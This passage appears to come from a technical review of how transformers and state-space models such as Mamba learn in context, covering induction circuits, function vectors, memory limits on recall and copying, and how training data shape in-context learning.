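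Mohan and colleagues also used a different kind of feature. Wang, Ge and colleagues expanded 768 activations into 24,576 features so that each could have a single meaning, whereas Mohan and colleagues compressed 768 activations into 230 and describe the result as a compact summary rather than a dictionary of separate meanings. A summary dimension that mixes many meanings is less likely to have a counterpart in another network. Their two models, Mamba-130M and GPT-2 Small, were also trained on different text. The 5% figure is therefore weak evidence against the earlier study. However, the gap between their activation similarity and their functional similarity points to a weakness of correlations. Two features can respond to the same words but feed into different computations, and detecting this requires intervening on the networks.

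### Tracing induction in Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues tested for induction by intervening on the states of Mamba's layers. They ran the model on prompts of the form A B ... A, where it should predict B, and on prompts where a different token followed the first A. They then patched the state of one layer at a time from the second kind of run into the first. Layer 17 mattered far more than any other for predicting B, and layer 20 had a weaker effect.

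Wang, Ge and colleagues traced the information backward from there. In the sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", a transformer joins C and 3 at the position of the 3, where a previous-token head records that C came before. In Mamba, the decisive input to the state arrived one position later, at the F. The convolution at F covers the last four tokens, which include C and 3. It combines the two, and the layer writes the result into the state. At the final C, the model reads out 3. They conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, except for this shift by one position. They saw the same delay in an early look at a different task and don't know what causes it. They acknowledge that their comparison of the circuits is qualitative.

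In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) at first seemed to find the opposite. They trained small networks from scratch on associative recall, in which a prompt lists pairs of keys and values, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", and then repeats one key. Each prompt had 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, so a network could not rely on memorized pairings. They tested an ordinary transformer, Mamba and several other designs, including Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and DeltaNet, another recurrent design.

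To locate the mechanism, they replaced the relevant key in the prompt with another symbol, which ruined the prediction. They then restored the original activation at a single position, at the input to the second layer. If restoring it at the value repairs the prediction, the first layer must have attached the key to its value for a later layer to find. If restoring it at the query (the repeated key at the end) repairs the prediction, the first layer must already have retrieved the answer. For the widest networks, the average probability of the correct answer was:

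| Network | Intact prompt | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 1% | 85% |

A test of accuracy alone would have made Mamba look like a slightly worse transformer, without revealing that the two models route information differently.

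When Arora and colleagues removed the convolution inside the Mamba layer, or shortened it to cover only the current token, Mamba failed to learn the task. A convolution over two tokens was enough for it to succeed. They also restored activations at the convolution's output, before the state update, and found that nine of ten trained Mamba networks that had learned the task to a meaningful degree moved the key's information to the *next* key, the token right after the value. The earlier study had found the same one-position shift in a language model.

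Mamba networks apparently tend to use the shift but don't need it. At the next key, a two-token convolution covers only that key and the value before it, not the original key. Networks with this convolution still learned the task, so they must have joined key and value somewhere else, most likely at the value itself.

### What happens without the convolution

In associative recall, a value always comes right after its key, which suits a convolution with a fixed pattern. Ordinary language is less regular. To complete "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", a model has to connect "chicken" with "John", and it should still do so if the text says John *decided to have* some chicken. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a second task, Associative Treecall. They generated strings from a random grammar in which some symbols are the "parents" of others and related symbols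 can be any distance apart, then asked for the parent or child of a given symbol.

Most architectures used the same route as before, and Mamba with its convolution performed best. But this time Mamba also learned the task without the convolution, and at the largest width it gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%, slightly more than the intact Based network's 92.2%. When the researchers repeated the patching test on this version, the prediction now recovered mainly when they patched the value. Without its convolution, Mamba had learned to attach the key to the value in one layer and look it up in the next, as a transformer does.

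For the question of whether in-context learning is one kind of thing, the study's most informative result is that the same architecture can learn either route, depending on the task and on whether a convenient component is available. Based, like Mamba, compresses the past into a fixed-size state, but it uses the transformer's route, probably because its convolutions and linear attention are in separate layers. So having a compressed memory doesn't by itself determine whether a network attaches keys to values in a separate step between layers.

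### So does Mamba do induction?

Arora and colleagues first describe Mamba as retrieving directly instead of using induction, but later in the same paper conclude that it does use induction. The two statements conflict only if "induction" means the same thing in both. In the narrow sense, a network does induction if one layer attaches the key to the value token and a later layer looks up the key there, which Mamba with its convolution usually doesn't do. In the broader sense, a network does induction if it associates the key with the value and then retrieves the value when the key comes back, which Mamba does within a single layer.

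| Network | What joins key and value | Where | What retrieves the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention in an earlier layer | At the value | Attention in a later layer |
| Based | A convolution layer | At the value | Linear attention in a later layer |
| Mamba | The convolution | Usually one token after the value | The state of the same layer |
| Mamba without convolution, tree task | An earlier layer | At the value | A later layer |

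The patching test at the layer boundary missed Mamba's first step because that step happens inside a layer. By the time the information reaches the second layer, Mamba has already stored the pair and retrieved the answer.

Whether this is one circuit or several depends on how finely it is described, and the right level of detail depends on which finding one wants to extend. The finding that a network fails when nothing can associate a key with its value should carry over to every row of the table, but a finding about which component to disable won't. For example, to erase the pairing of C and 3 from a transformer's memory, a researcher would intervene at the position of the 3. In Mamba, editing the state at that position would usually be one token too early, because the layer would not yet have written the pair.

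Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, present a newer version of Mamba that can do without the separate short convolution. Its update adds both the current token's product, $B_t x_t$, and the previous token's product, $B_{t-1} x_{t-1}$, to the state, with a separate weight for each. The researchers describe the previous token's term as an implicit convolution, and find that it can replace the explicit one when some constant terms are also added to $B$ and $C$. At 1.5 billion parameters, even the simpler of their two versions was 0.6 percentage points more accurate on average than the next best recurrent design.

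The form of Mamba-3's update suggests that the implicit convolution doesn't take over the job of joining keys to values. Each product in the update pairs a token's write vector $B$ with the *same* token's content $x$, so a single layer that sees only separate tokens can't store the content "3" under the address "C". The old convolution made this possible by mixing neighboring tokens before the layer computed $B$ or $x$. If a Mamba-3 model without the explicit convolution does induction, it should need one layer to bring neighboring tokens together and another to do the lookup, which would make it more like a transformer than its predecessors were. The patching test that Arora and colleagues used could check this inference.

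### Function vectors in larger models

Induction is only one mechanism in transformers, and few-shot accuracy depends more on function-vector heads. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared seven language models with roughly 1 to 1.5 billion weights and looked for these heads in all except Gemma 3. Three of the seven were transformers (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5), two were state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), and two were hybrids that combine attention with Mamba. Hymba runs attention and Mamba side by side in every layer, while Zamba2 stacks 37 Mamba-2 layers and six attention layers.

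The researchers used 17 tasks that call for stored knowledge, such as naming capitals, and 16 that require understanding a short text, such as detecting hate speech. The models behaved alike in many ways. All of them did worse when more of the labels in the demonstrations were wrong, and when most were wrong, extra demonstrations lowered performance further. When they consistently swapped the labels on the text tasks, so that "hate" meant "non-hate", every model improved with demonstrations. Recognizing a familiar task would not be enough to produce this improvement, so models of every architecture tested showed some task learning.

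The models differed, however, in how much they gained from demonstrations. With correct labels, the transformers, Mamba and Hymba gained on the text tasks, but Mamba-2 and Zamba2 gained very little. The transformers also gained most from demonstrations with swapped labels.

To compare the models' internals, Wang, Tse and Zhu used Todd and colleagues' method, treating the parallel units of a state-space layer as attention heads. They then tested the highest-scoring heads by adding their average outputs to a prompt without demonstrations and, in a separate test, by disabling them.

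Adding the outputs improved performance on the knowledge tasks in the transformers, the original Mamba and the hybrids, but made little difference in Mamba-2. Disabling the top heads, however, hurt Mamba-2 about as much as it hurt the others. The researchers conclude that Mamba-2 uses these heads for something other than retrieving the task, and suggest that each of its heads may be too small to represent a task on its own.

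This may be right, but the comparison between the two Mambas is uneven. The original Mamba isn't divided into heads, so the researchers counted each layer as one. Adding the output of a "head" therefore meant changing an entire layer in Mamba but only a small part of one in Mamba-2. If Mamba-2 spreads its task information over many small heads, adding the outputs of the top few might do little even if the network uses something like a function vector. The result is good evidence that Mamba-2 doesn't concentrate this information in a few heads, but weaker evidence that it uses a different mechanism.

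Even so, the result is a warning against reading too much into the formal equivalence. Mamba-2 is the version whose core can be written as a form of attention, but on this test it resembled transformers less than the original Mamba did.

The type of task mattered as well as the architecture. Adding function vectors helped mostly on the knowledge tasks and had smaller, less consistent effects on the text tasks. In most of the models, the two groups of tasks had largely different top heads. A finding about function vectors in naming capitals may therefore be more likely to hold for another architecture doing the same task than for the same model detecting hate speech.

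Wang, Tse and Zhu point out that they had no control over the models' training data. Some of the differences they found between architectures could therefore be due to the data. Wang, Ge and colleagues had avoided this problem by choosing two models trained on the same text.

### Networks with both kinds of layer

The hybrids reduce this problem, because their attention and Mamba layers were trained together in one network on the same data. In both hybrids, the heads that carried function vectors were mainly attention heads. This is striking for Zamba2, which has six attention layers with 32 heads each and 37 Mamba-2 layers with 64 each, so only 192 of its 2,560 heads (7.5%) are attention heads. On the text tasks, adding the outputs of the top Mamba heads lowered the performance of both hybrids. In Hymba, though, adding the outputs of both kinds of heads worked better than adding those of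 attention heads alone, so the division of labor was not complete.

A state-space layer may thus play a different role when the model also has attention. In the original Mamba, which has no attention layers, the state-space layers carried function vectors, whereas in Hymba the attention layers mostly did. We therefore can't assume that a circuit found in a pure state-space model also exists in the state-space layers of a hybrid.

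This matters in practice because hybrids are no longer experimental. Lahoti and colleagues cite large hybrids from NVIDIA, Tencent and the developers of Kimi and Qwen, built with layers of Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet, a relative of DeltaNet. NVIDIA added new models to its open Nemotron 3.5 family in October 2026 (Briski, 2026, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*). At least one model in the family, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, is a hybrid, since NVIDIA lists it under Nemotron-H, its combination of Mamba and attention layers. It has about 30 billion weights, roughly 20 times as many as the hybrids that Wang, Tse and Zhu examined. Given their results, the attention layers are the obvious place to start looking for function vectors in such a model, but two small hybrids are weak evidence of what researchers would find there.

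## What a fixed-size memory costs in learning from context

A state-space model has a fixed-size state, so a long enough prompt can contain more information than the model can store, whatever circuit it has learned. This limit matters more for tasks that require the model to keep more of the prompt.

### Copying

Copying a random string requires the model to keep all of it. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, gave models $L$ random tokens followed by a marker, after which the model had to reproduce the tokens in order. They proved a limit on fixed-size states by counting. A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ values. Once the model reaches the marker, its output depends only on its state, so it can produce at most $2^b$ different copies. With an alphabet of $D$ symbols there are $D^L$ equally likely strings, so

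$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{2^b}{D^L}.$$

There are about $2^{47}$ strings of ten letters. A model with a 40-bit state can therefore copy at most about one in 128 of them, even if it has billions of weights and unlimited time for each update.

Transformers also need this memory, but theirs grows with the string. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by an extended form of induction. The first layer gives each position a code for the last $n$ tokens. The second finds the earlier position with the same code and outputs the token that came next. Copying can fail only if some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice, and in a random string the probability of that is below $L^2 D^{-n}$. For 300 random letters ($L = 300$, $D = 26$) and $n = 5$, it is under 0.8%. Increasing $n$ by one makes the network slightly wider but greatly extends the length it can handle.

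In their experiments, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When the training strings had at most 50 tokens, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings were longer, while a transformer with the position encoding from the construction copied strings of 1,000 tokens almost perfectly. The transformer's accuracy dropped when the researchers planted repeated runs of five or more tokens, so it probably did rely on matching runs of about that length.

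Another pair of tasks isolates the effect of memory. In both, the model has to find a short run of tokens in a longer string and output what follows it. Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training when the string came first, because nothing yet indicated which part it would need. It handled longer strings perfectly when the run came first, because it could ignore everything that didn't match. For the same reason, repeating a prompt can help a recurrent language model. As *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) notes in discussing earlier research, the model has already processed the question when it reads the text again.

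Jelassi and colleagues also gave language models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With at least 70 entries, a Pythia transformer with 410 million weights beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although Mamba models are generally slightly better than Pythia models of the same size at predicting the text both were trained on. The researchers estimated that the larger Mamba models had enough bits to store the texts they failed to copy, so the counting argument doesn't explain this result, and something other than the size of the state must have limited them.

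### Three jobs in learning a rule

Most in-context learning doesn't require a complete copy of the prompt. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, studied regression, where a short list of weights can summarize the evidence. In their version, the response at step $s$ may come from an earlier input:

$$y_s = x_{\rho(s)} \cdot \theta + \text{noise}.$$

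The hidden rule $\theta$ stays the same throughout the prompt, and $\rho(s)$ is the step whose input produced the response. The model has to pair each response with its input (assembling evidence), combine the pairs into an estimate of $\theta$ (maintaining a belief), and find the input that will produce the next response (addressing).

They measured performance by cumulative regret, which is the model's expected loss minus that of the best Bayesian predictor, added up over all $T$ steps. The average excess loss per step stays constant if regret grows in proportion to $T$, but shrinks toward zero if regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

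#### Maintaining a belief

When each response comes from the input beside it, forming the belief is the only difficult part. One layer of linear attention, or one state-space layer with a fixed update, can at best weight each piece of evidence by its age. The best weighting for linear attention is equal across a window of recent steps, while the best for the state-space layer decays exponentially with age, so each step counts a little less than the one after it.

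Forgetting older demonstrations can help even when the rule never changes, because these simple layers can't adjust their weights to the number of demonstrations they have seen. Suppose attention gives each of the last ten demonstrations a weight of 0.1, while the state-space layer gives the newest 0.18 and each older one about 0.82 times the weight of the next. In the long run, both estimates are equally noisy. After five demonstrations, however, attention's weights add up to 0.5 and the state-space layer's to 0.63, so on average attention's estimate is half the true value. From about the eighth demonstration, attention's weights fall short of 1 by less than the state-space layer's do. But over the whole prompt, the squared shortfalls add up to 3.85 for attention and 3.0 for the state-space layer.

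Arda and colleagues proved that exponential weighting achieves the lowest possible regret of any weighting based only on age. Even with the best window for the prompt's length, uniform weighting has at least 15% more regret (a factor of $2/\sqrt{3}$). Transformers can overcome this disadvantage, because normalization or extra layers let both families do better than any weighting based only on age.

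Architecture seems to affect what the models learn. The researchers trained a one-layer LLaMA-type transformer and a one-layer Mamba-2 on two tasks, one where the optimal weighting was uniform and one where it was exponential. On both tasks, the transformer learned a flatter weighting and Mamba-2 learned a decaying one. Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's regret on the uniform task, and the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's on the exponential task. Starting each model from parameters that favored the other pattern largely closed both gaps. So each model could represent either weighting, but ordinary training led it toward one of them.

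#### Finding the right input by position

If each response belongs to the input $K$ steps earlier, one layer of attention can't assemble the evidence, however wide it is or however much text it keeps. Two layers can, and so can a single state-space layer whose convolution covers $K+1$ tokens. But even with softmax, attention has to keep a window that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ to maintain its belief, while the state-space model needs only its state and the last few tokens. When $K$ is small compared with $\sqrt{T}$, the state-space model's regret grows at the same rate as attention's, but it uses less memory.

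An experiment tested this on a task in which models predicted rewards that arrived 16 steps late. A score of 0 matched a predictor that ignores the prompt, and a score of 1 matched the Bayesian predictor. Transformers scored near zero until their attention window covered 17 tokens, and Mamba-2 models until their convolution did. The one-layer transformer scored near zero at every window size. Among models that scored above 0.8, the smallest memory used by a transformer was 5.2 times the smallest used by a Mamba-2.

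#### Finding the right input by content

In the last version, every input has a label, and each response belongs to the most recent earlier input with the same label. The labels come in random order, so the right input is not at a fixed distance. Rough matching is enough for assembling evidence because wrong pairings average out over many steps, but addressing requires finding one particular input, so the match must be precise.

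Softmax concentrates attention on the best match. Suppose the right label gets a match score of 10 and each of 99 wrong ones gets 3. Linear attention gives the right one 3% of the total weight, while softmax gives it 92%. This tolerance for imperfect matches lets a transformer pack many labels into few dimensions, so it needs a width proportional to $\log R$ to distinguish $R$ labels. A state-space model has to keep the candidates separate in its state, which takes a width roughly proportional to $R$. Doubling the number of labels therefore roughly doubles the state-space model's width but adds only a constant amount to the transformer's.

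Linear attention, and state-space models without sigmoid gates, fail on this task at any fixed depth, no matter how wide they are. (A sigmoid gate maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, so it can switch almost fully on or off.) In tests with 32 labels, a transformer without softmax and a Mamba-2 with fixed updates and simplified writing to its state both stayed far below the Bayesian predictor. The full models did much better. As the number of labels rose from 8 to 128, the smallest width at which a transformer scored 0.8 stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed grew rapidly.

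The proof of the width gap covers state-space models in which only the first layer has input-dependent updates. Every layer of Mamba-2 has them, so the evidence for Mamba-2 is the experiment, which agrees with the theory but covers a small range of sizes.

### Counting transitions

A fixed state is enough when the useful information in a prompt fits in a small table. *From Markov to Laplace* reports that a single Mamba-2 layer trained on random Markov chains learned the optimal predictor for new chains. Let $n$ be the number of times the current symbol has occurred before and $n_j$ the number of times symbol $j$ followed it. With two symbols, the optimal probability of $j$ is

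$$\frac{n_j + \beta}{n + 2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ depends on how the chains were drawn. If B has followed A in four of five cases and $\beta = 1$, the prediction is 5/7, or 0.71.

The researchers showed how the layer can do this by holding a table of transition counts in its state. The convolution covers the last two symbols, so the layer can add one to the matching entry, and the current symbol selects which row to read. The trained layer kept almost everything, unlike the exponential weighting in the regression task. It could do so because the model converts counts into probabilities at the end, dividing them by a total that grows with the evidence. When an added symbol signaled a switch to a new chain, Mamba learned to clear its state at that symbol.

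Without the convolution, the layer failed. If the next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols, the convolution has to cover $k+1$ symbols, since otherwise the layer can be unable to tell apart two texts with different transition counts. A one-layer transformer also failed, while a two-layer one succeeded.

The table becomes a problem as $k$ grows. With two symbols there are $2^k$ possible contexts, which is over a million at $k = 20$. The researchers proved that the state of any recurrent model, however deep, has to grow at least in proportion to $2^k$ to match the optimal predictor. The best known transformer construction has three layers and a width that grows only linearly with $k$. However, a prompt has to be over a million tokens long to include every context at $k = 20$, and the transformer would have to keep the whole prompt in memory.

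### Learning a formal language

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, used a harder task, in which the best summary of the context isn't a simple table. They generated random automata, small machines that produce strings by moving among 4 to 12 hidden states. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, and the model had to predict which symbols could come next. None of the test automata had appeared in training.

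Transformers clearly outperformed the recurrent and convolutional models at learning a language from a prompt. Except with very large training sets, most of those models did worse than a simple program that counts which symbols follow each short run of symbols. On an easier recall task, all but one of the ten architectures succeeded with 5,000 training examples, so a good recall score is weak evidence that a model can learn a language from a prompt.

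The transformers had formed induction heads that match the last two symbols instead of only the last one. Akyürek and colleagues built fixed versions of such heads, matching one, two or three symbols, into two recurrent models, RetNet and GLA. With 2,500 training examples, this raised accuracy from 80% to 94% in RetNet and from 53% to 95% in GLA. An ordinary transformer reached 93%.

This identifies what the recurrent models lacked, but with the remedy, their memory no longer has a fixed size. The new heads need a record of which runs have occurred in the prompt. The researchers point out that a compact index can hold this record, but the index still grows with the number of distinct runs.

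### How much of the recall gap comes from training?

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, derived the state size a model needs for associative recall. To recall $N_f$ key-value pairs from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens with high probability, the state must grow in proportion to $N_f \log V$, and a state of that order is enough. Mamba compresses tokens into short codes that overlap a little, so each stored pair interferes slightly with the others.

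Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found the same kind of scaling in linear attention and its relatives. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a state of $S$ numbers could recall about $S/32$ pairs, so 1,024 numbers were enough for about 32 pairs. The number of weights mattered much less. This capacity is far below the limit set by the number of bits in the state. Half of the tokens were values, so each value carries 12 bits, and 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each could in principle hold over 1,300 values. Using a similar ratio for a larger vocabulary, they predicted that one layer of a small language model could recall about 3,600 pairs. When they trained such layers on 4,096 pairs, DeltaNet recalled 3,442 and plain linear attention recalled 3,018.

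Ordinary language models with these layers use far less than this capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained recurrent models and a softmax transformer, each with about 340 million weights, on the same text. On most tokens, the recurrent models did about as well as the transformer. The gap was largest when a rare word reappeared after the same preceding word at least 512 tokens later, where the recurrent models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 higher. Only about 1.7% of tokens repeated a rare pair from earlier in the text, so better recall would have reduced the average training loss very little.

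The researchers then changed the last fifth of training by repeating sentences within the text and giving more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. These changes closed the long-distance recall gap with the softmax transformer without any change to the architecture, but they made general text prediction slightly worse. The softmax transformer had received ordinary training, however, and the same changes might have improved it too.

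Poor choices of learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, may have exaggerated the gap in earlier comparisons. *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) found that Mamba solved recall tasks only within a narrow range of learning rates, which earlier tests could easily miss, while transformers succeeded over a wide range. On Jelassi and colleagues' copying task, a 12-layer Mamba with 80 million weights scored 0%. Doubling its depth, which brought it to 150 million weights, raised the score to 16%. Widening it to the same total instead raised the score to 100%, matching a transformer of that size. Extra width enlarges each layer's state, so the result of comparing models with equal total weights can depend on whether those weights add width or depth.

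*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) gives the clearest case of recall failing for a reason other than limited capacity. Its recurrent models had to recall one of just four pairs after reading a stretch of distracting tokens. All of them performed at chance, even though one design could recall 32 pairs without distractors. Boesch and Wee then varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training. A design that read the text in both directions succeeded in seven of ten training runs, compared with one of ten when they only gave it more questions per text. A forward-only version trained with both changes succeeded in five of ten. These networks were tiny, so the success rates may not carry over to language models, but the results show that chance-level recall can be a failure of training.

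Boesch and Wee's results also bear on a disagreement about convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a well-tuned Mamba could perform recall without it. Boesch and Wee found that tuning made up for most of the performance lost without convolution in a gated DeltaNet, which reached 87%, but for hardly any of it in their version of Mamba-2, which never got above 17%. The effect of leaving out a component therefore seems to depend on the rest of the design as well as on tuning.

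### Limits and removable costs

Some of these failures disappear with more width or better training, others only with a different component, and one remains as long as the memory has a fixed size.

| Failure | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Recurrent models recall less than their state could hold | A better learning rate, or training that rewards recall at varied distances |
| A state is too small for the pairs or counts in a prompt | A larger state, until prompts get longer still |
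| One-layer attention can't pair a response with an earlier input | A second layer |
| Linear attention of fixed depth can't find an input by its label | Softmax, but not more width |
| A fixed state can't recall a constant share of an ever-longer prompt | Only memory that grows with the prompt |

The last row follows from counting. According to *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026), a state of $q$ bits can store at most $q / \log_2 V$ independent symbols from an alphabet of $V$. If a task requires the model to recall a tenth of the prompt, a long enough prompt will require more symbols than the state can store, however the model is trained. Real text is partly predictable, so a state can store more of it, but there is still a limit.

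The same limit applies to a transformer with a fixed window. GPT-3 could look up anything in its last 2,048 tokens but nothing earlier, so it could not have recalled a tenth of a prompt longer than 20,480 tokens.

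## Which generalizations hold across mechanisms

The limit on recall holds for any memory of fixed size, even a notebook, so it is not specific to in-context learners. A law about them would have to concern learning. Research on several different systems has produced four candidates, which concern how much extra demonstrations help, the number of training tasks, the kind of training data and the length of training.

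### More demonstrations help, up to a point

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, compared 13 architectures: two transformers, three older recurrent networks, two convolutional networks, and six newer designs based on state-space models or related ideas, including Mamba. They trained each from scratch on associative recall, linear regression and assigning points to labeled clusters. On the easiest versions of these tasks, the best run of every architecture improved with more examples in the prompt, up to the longest prompts used in training. On the hardest regression problems, the transformers, Mamba and RetNet matched ridge regression after 31 examples.

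For a Bayesian predictor, the gains have to shrink eventually. Suppose a prompt comes from one of $M$ equally common tasks, and compare the predictor with one that knows the task from the start. If $L_n$ is the predictor's average extra loss on the $n$-th demonstration, then

$$L_1 + L_2 + \cdots + L_N \le \ln M$$

for a prompt of any length $N$. With 128 tasks, the total is at most 4.85. If the demonstrations are independent examples of the task, $L_n$ also never increases, so by the hundredth demonstration it is at most 0.05. Any network whose predictions come close to the Bayesian ones must level off in the same way, whatever its circuits.

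The law fails on prompts longer than those in training. Lee and colleagues tested prompts with up to 1,024 examples, and most architectures eventually got worse. The transformers and several state-space designs declined most. RetNet, RWKV and the older recurrent networks declined less, perhaps because they rely more on recent context. An optimal predictor would not get worse with extra examples, so these declines are departures from the optimum that differ by architecture.

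Lee and colleagues also trained small language models, with about 33 million weights, on simple children's stories. The abrupt rise in token-loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had found while training transformers also appeared in most architectures, even though most of these designs have no attention heads. When prompts consistently swapped "happy" and "sad", most of the models failed to learn the swap, and only Hyena, one of the newer designs, improved steadily, up to five examples per class. The models that Wang, Tse and Zhu tested had at least 30 times as many weights, and all of them improved with swapped labels, so the failure probably had more to do with size or training data than with architecture.

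### Which data favor learning from context

A network can often answer a query either from the prompt or from associations stored in its weights during training. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied how the training data affect which source a transformer uses. They used images of handwritten characters from about 1,600 classes, each with a fixed label. Every training sequence contained eight labeled images and then a query image. In "bursty" sequences, the query's class appeared three times among the eight, so the network could copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights. In the other sequences, the images were chosen at random, so the prompt rarely helped.

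To test in-context learning, Chan and colleagues used two new classes and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each prompt. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar classes with their usual labels but left the query's class out of the prompt. A larger share of bursty sequences raised the in-context score and lowered the in-weights score. Increasing the number of classes, which made each class rarer, had the same effects. In-context learning also increased when a class could have several labels or when its images varied more.

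In Chan and colleagues' experiments, having many rare classes favored in-context learning, while a moderate skew in class frequencies allowed one network to both memorize and learn in context. They made the frequency of the $r$-th most common class proportional to $1/r^a$, so a higher $a$ meant more skew. With $a = 0$, all 12,800 classes were equally rare, and the transformer learned in context without memorizing. Increasing $a$ reduced in-context learning. At $a = 1$, which is roughly the skew of word frequencies in natural languages, the network memorized the common classes and still learned well in context.

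Azizian and Hasan present their theory as an explanation of why heavier tails help only up to a point in image experiments. But the tails in their theory are tasks with extreme parameter values, while the tails in those experiments are rare classes, so a law about "long-tailed data" would treat two different things as one.

Chan and colleagues also tested recurrent networks with the same depth, width and number of weights as the transformer. None scored above chance on the in-context test, so the researchers concluded that architecture mattered as well as data. Recurrent networks had learned other tasks in context years earlier, so this failure could at most apply to data of this kind. But when Lee and colleagues repeated the image experiment, all three of their recurrent networks learned in context in their best runs if at least 90% of the training sequences were bursty. LightConv, a simple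 convolutional network, was the only architecture that never did.

The recurrent networks still failed on average, and Lee and colleagues attributed the successes to lucky training settings. RetNet, which had done well on the earlier tasks, learned in context in only two of 108 runs. The 2022 result is better evidence of what training usually produces than of what recurrent networks can do. Oh and colleagues have since proved that a trained Mamba needs about as many demonstrations as a softmax transformer on their nonlinear regression problem.

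Burstiness promotes in-context learning across architectures, but they differ in how much they need. Hyena and a Llama 2-style transformer tended to learn in context when half the sequences were bursty, whereas GPT-2, Mamba, H3 and RWKV did so consistently only at 90%. No architecture learned in context without bursty sequences, but this is almost true by definition, because the prompts then contained hardly anything worth learning.

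### An ability that can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. In-context accuracy peaked and then declined while the training loss kept falling, and the network slowly came to rely on labels stored in its weights. This was surprising, because copying the label from the prompt would have given the right answer every time.

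Adding layers did not prevent the decline. Increasing the number of classes slowed it, even when Singh and colleagues kept the total number of images fixed. A moderate skew in class frequencies also slowed it. Penalizing large weights seemed to stop it over the training times they tested, but too large a penalty brought it back. The penalty helped when they applied it only to the feedforward layers or only to the image encoder, but not only to the attention layers. Their explanation is that the two strategies compete for space in the network, so penalizing the layers that store labels leaves more room for in-context learning.

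According to *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), the decline occurs when a network can solve the training task both from the context and by memorizing. In that paper's own main experiments, however, each of about 410 million prompts had a new set of class vectors, so there was no fixed mapping to memorize. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reproduced the decline in transformers trained on Markov chains and found that some neurons encoded the transitions of particular states afterward, though none had while the network was still generalizing.

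Singh and colleagues did not test large language models. They suggest that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of natural language may explain why nobody had reported the decline in these models.

### Training as a trade between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues derive both the decline and the effect of task diversity from a single formula. They trained transformers in three settings:

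- **Balls and urns.** Each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types. The network sees a series of draws and predicts the next one.
- **Linear regression.** Each task is a list of weights, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments.
- **Classification.** Each prompt lists noisy items with labels of 0 or 1, then shows one of the items again without its label.

In each setting they varied the number of training tasks $D$ and the number of training steps $N$. They compared the networks with the two Bayesian predictors from their reply to Raventós and colleagues: the memorizing predictor, which assumes that the prompt comes from one of the training tasks, and the generalizing predictor, which does not. For the urns, the generalizing predictor counts the balls of each type and adds a constant to each count. As with Gibson and colleagues' Markov chains, the transformers memorized when there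 were few tasks and generalized when there were many. With an intermediate number, they generalized first during training and memorized later.

The formula treats a network's prediction as a weighted average of the two predictors, $P_M$ (memorizing) and $P_G$ (generalizing):

$$\hat p = w\,P_M + (1-w)\,P_G, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K.$$

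Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training data, and $\Delta K$ is how much more complex that predictor is. The formula assumes that networks start out biased toward simple solutions, and that evidence from training accumulates more slowly than the number of steps because the loss falls along a power law. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data that each predictor needs and measured the smallest resulting file. The memorizing predictor needs a list of all $D$ tasks, so its file grows with $D$. They raised the file sizes to a fitted power $\beta$ before taking the difference.

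As a made-up example, suppose $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.1$ and $\Delta K = 20$. After 10,000 steps, $\eta$ is $0.1 \times 100 - 20 = -10$, so the memorizing predictor has almost no weight. After 40,000 steps the two predictors have equal weight, and after 62,500 the memorizing predictor has 99% of the weight. If extra tasks doubled $\Delta K$ to 40 and left everything else the same, the weights would become equal at step 160,000.

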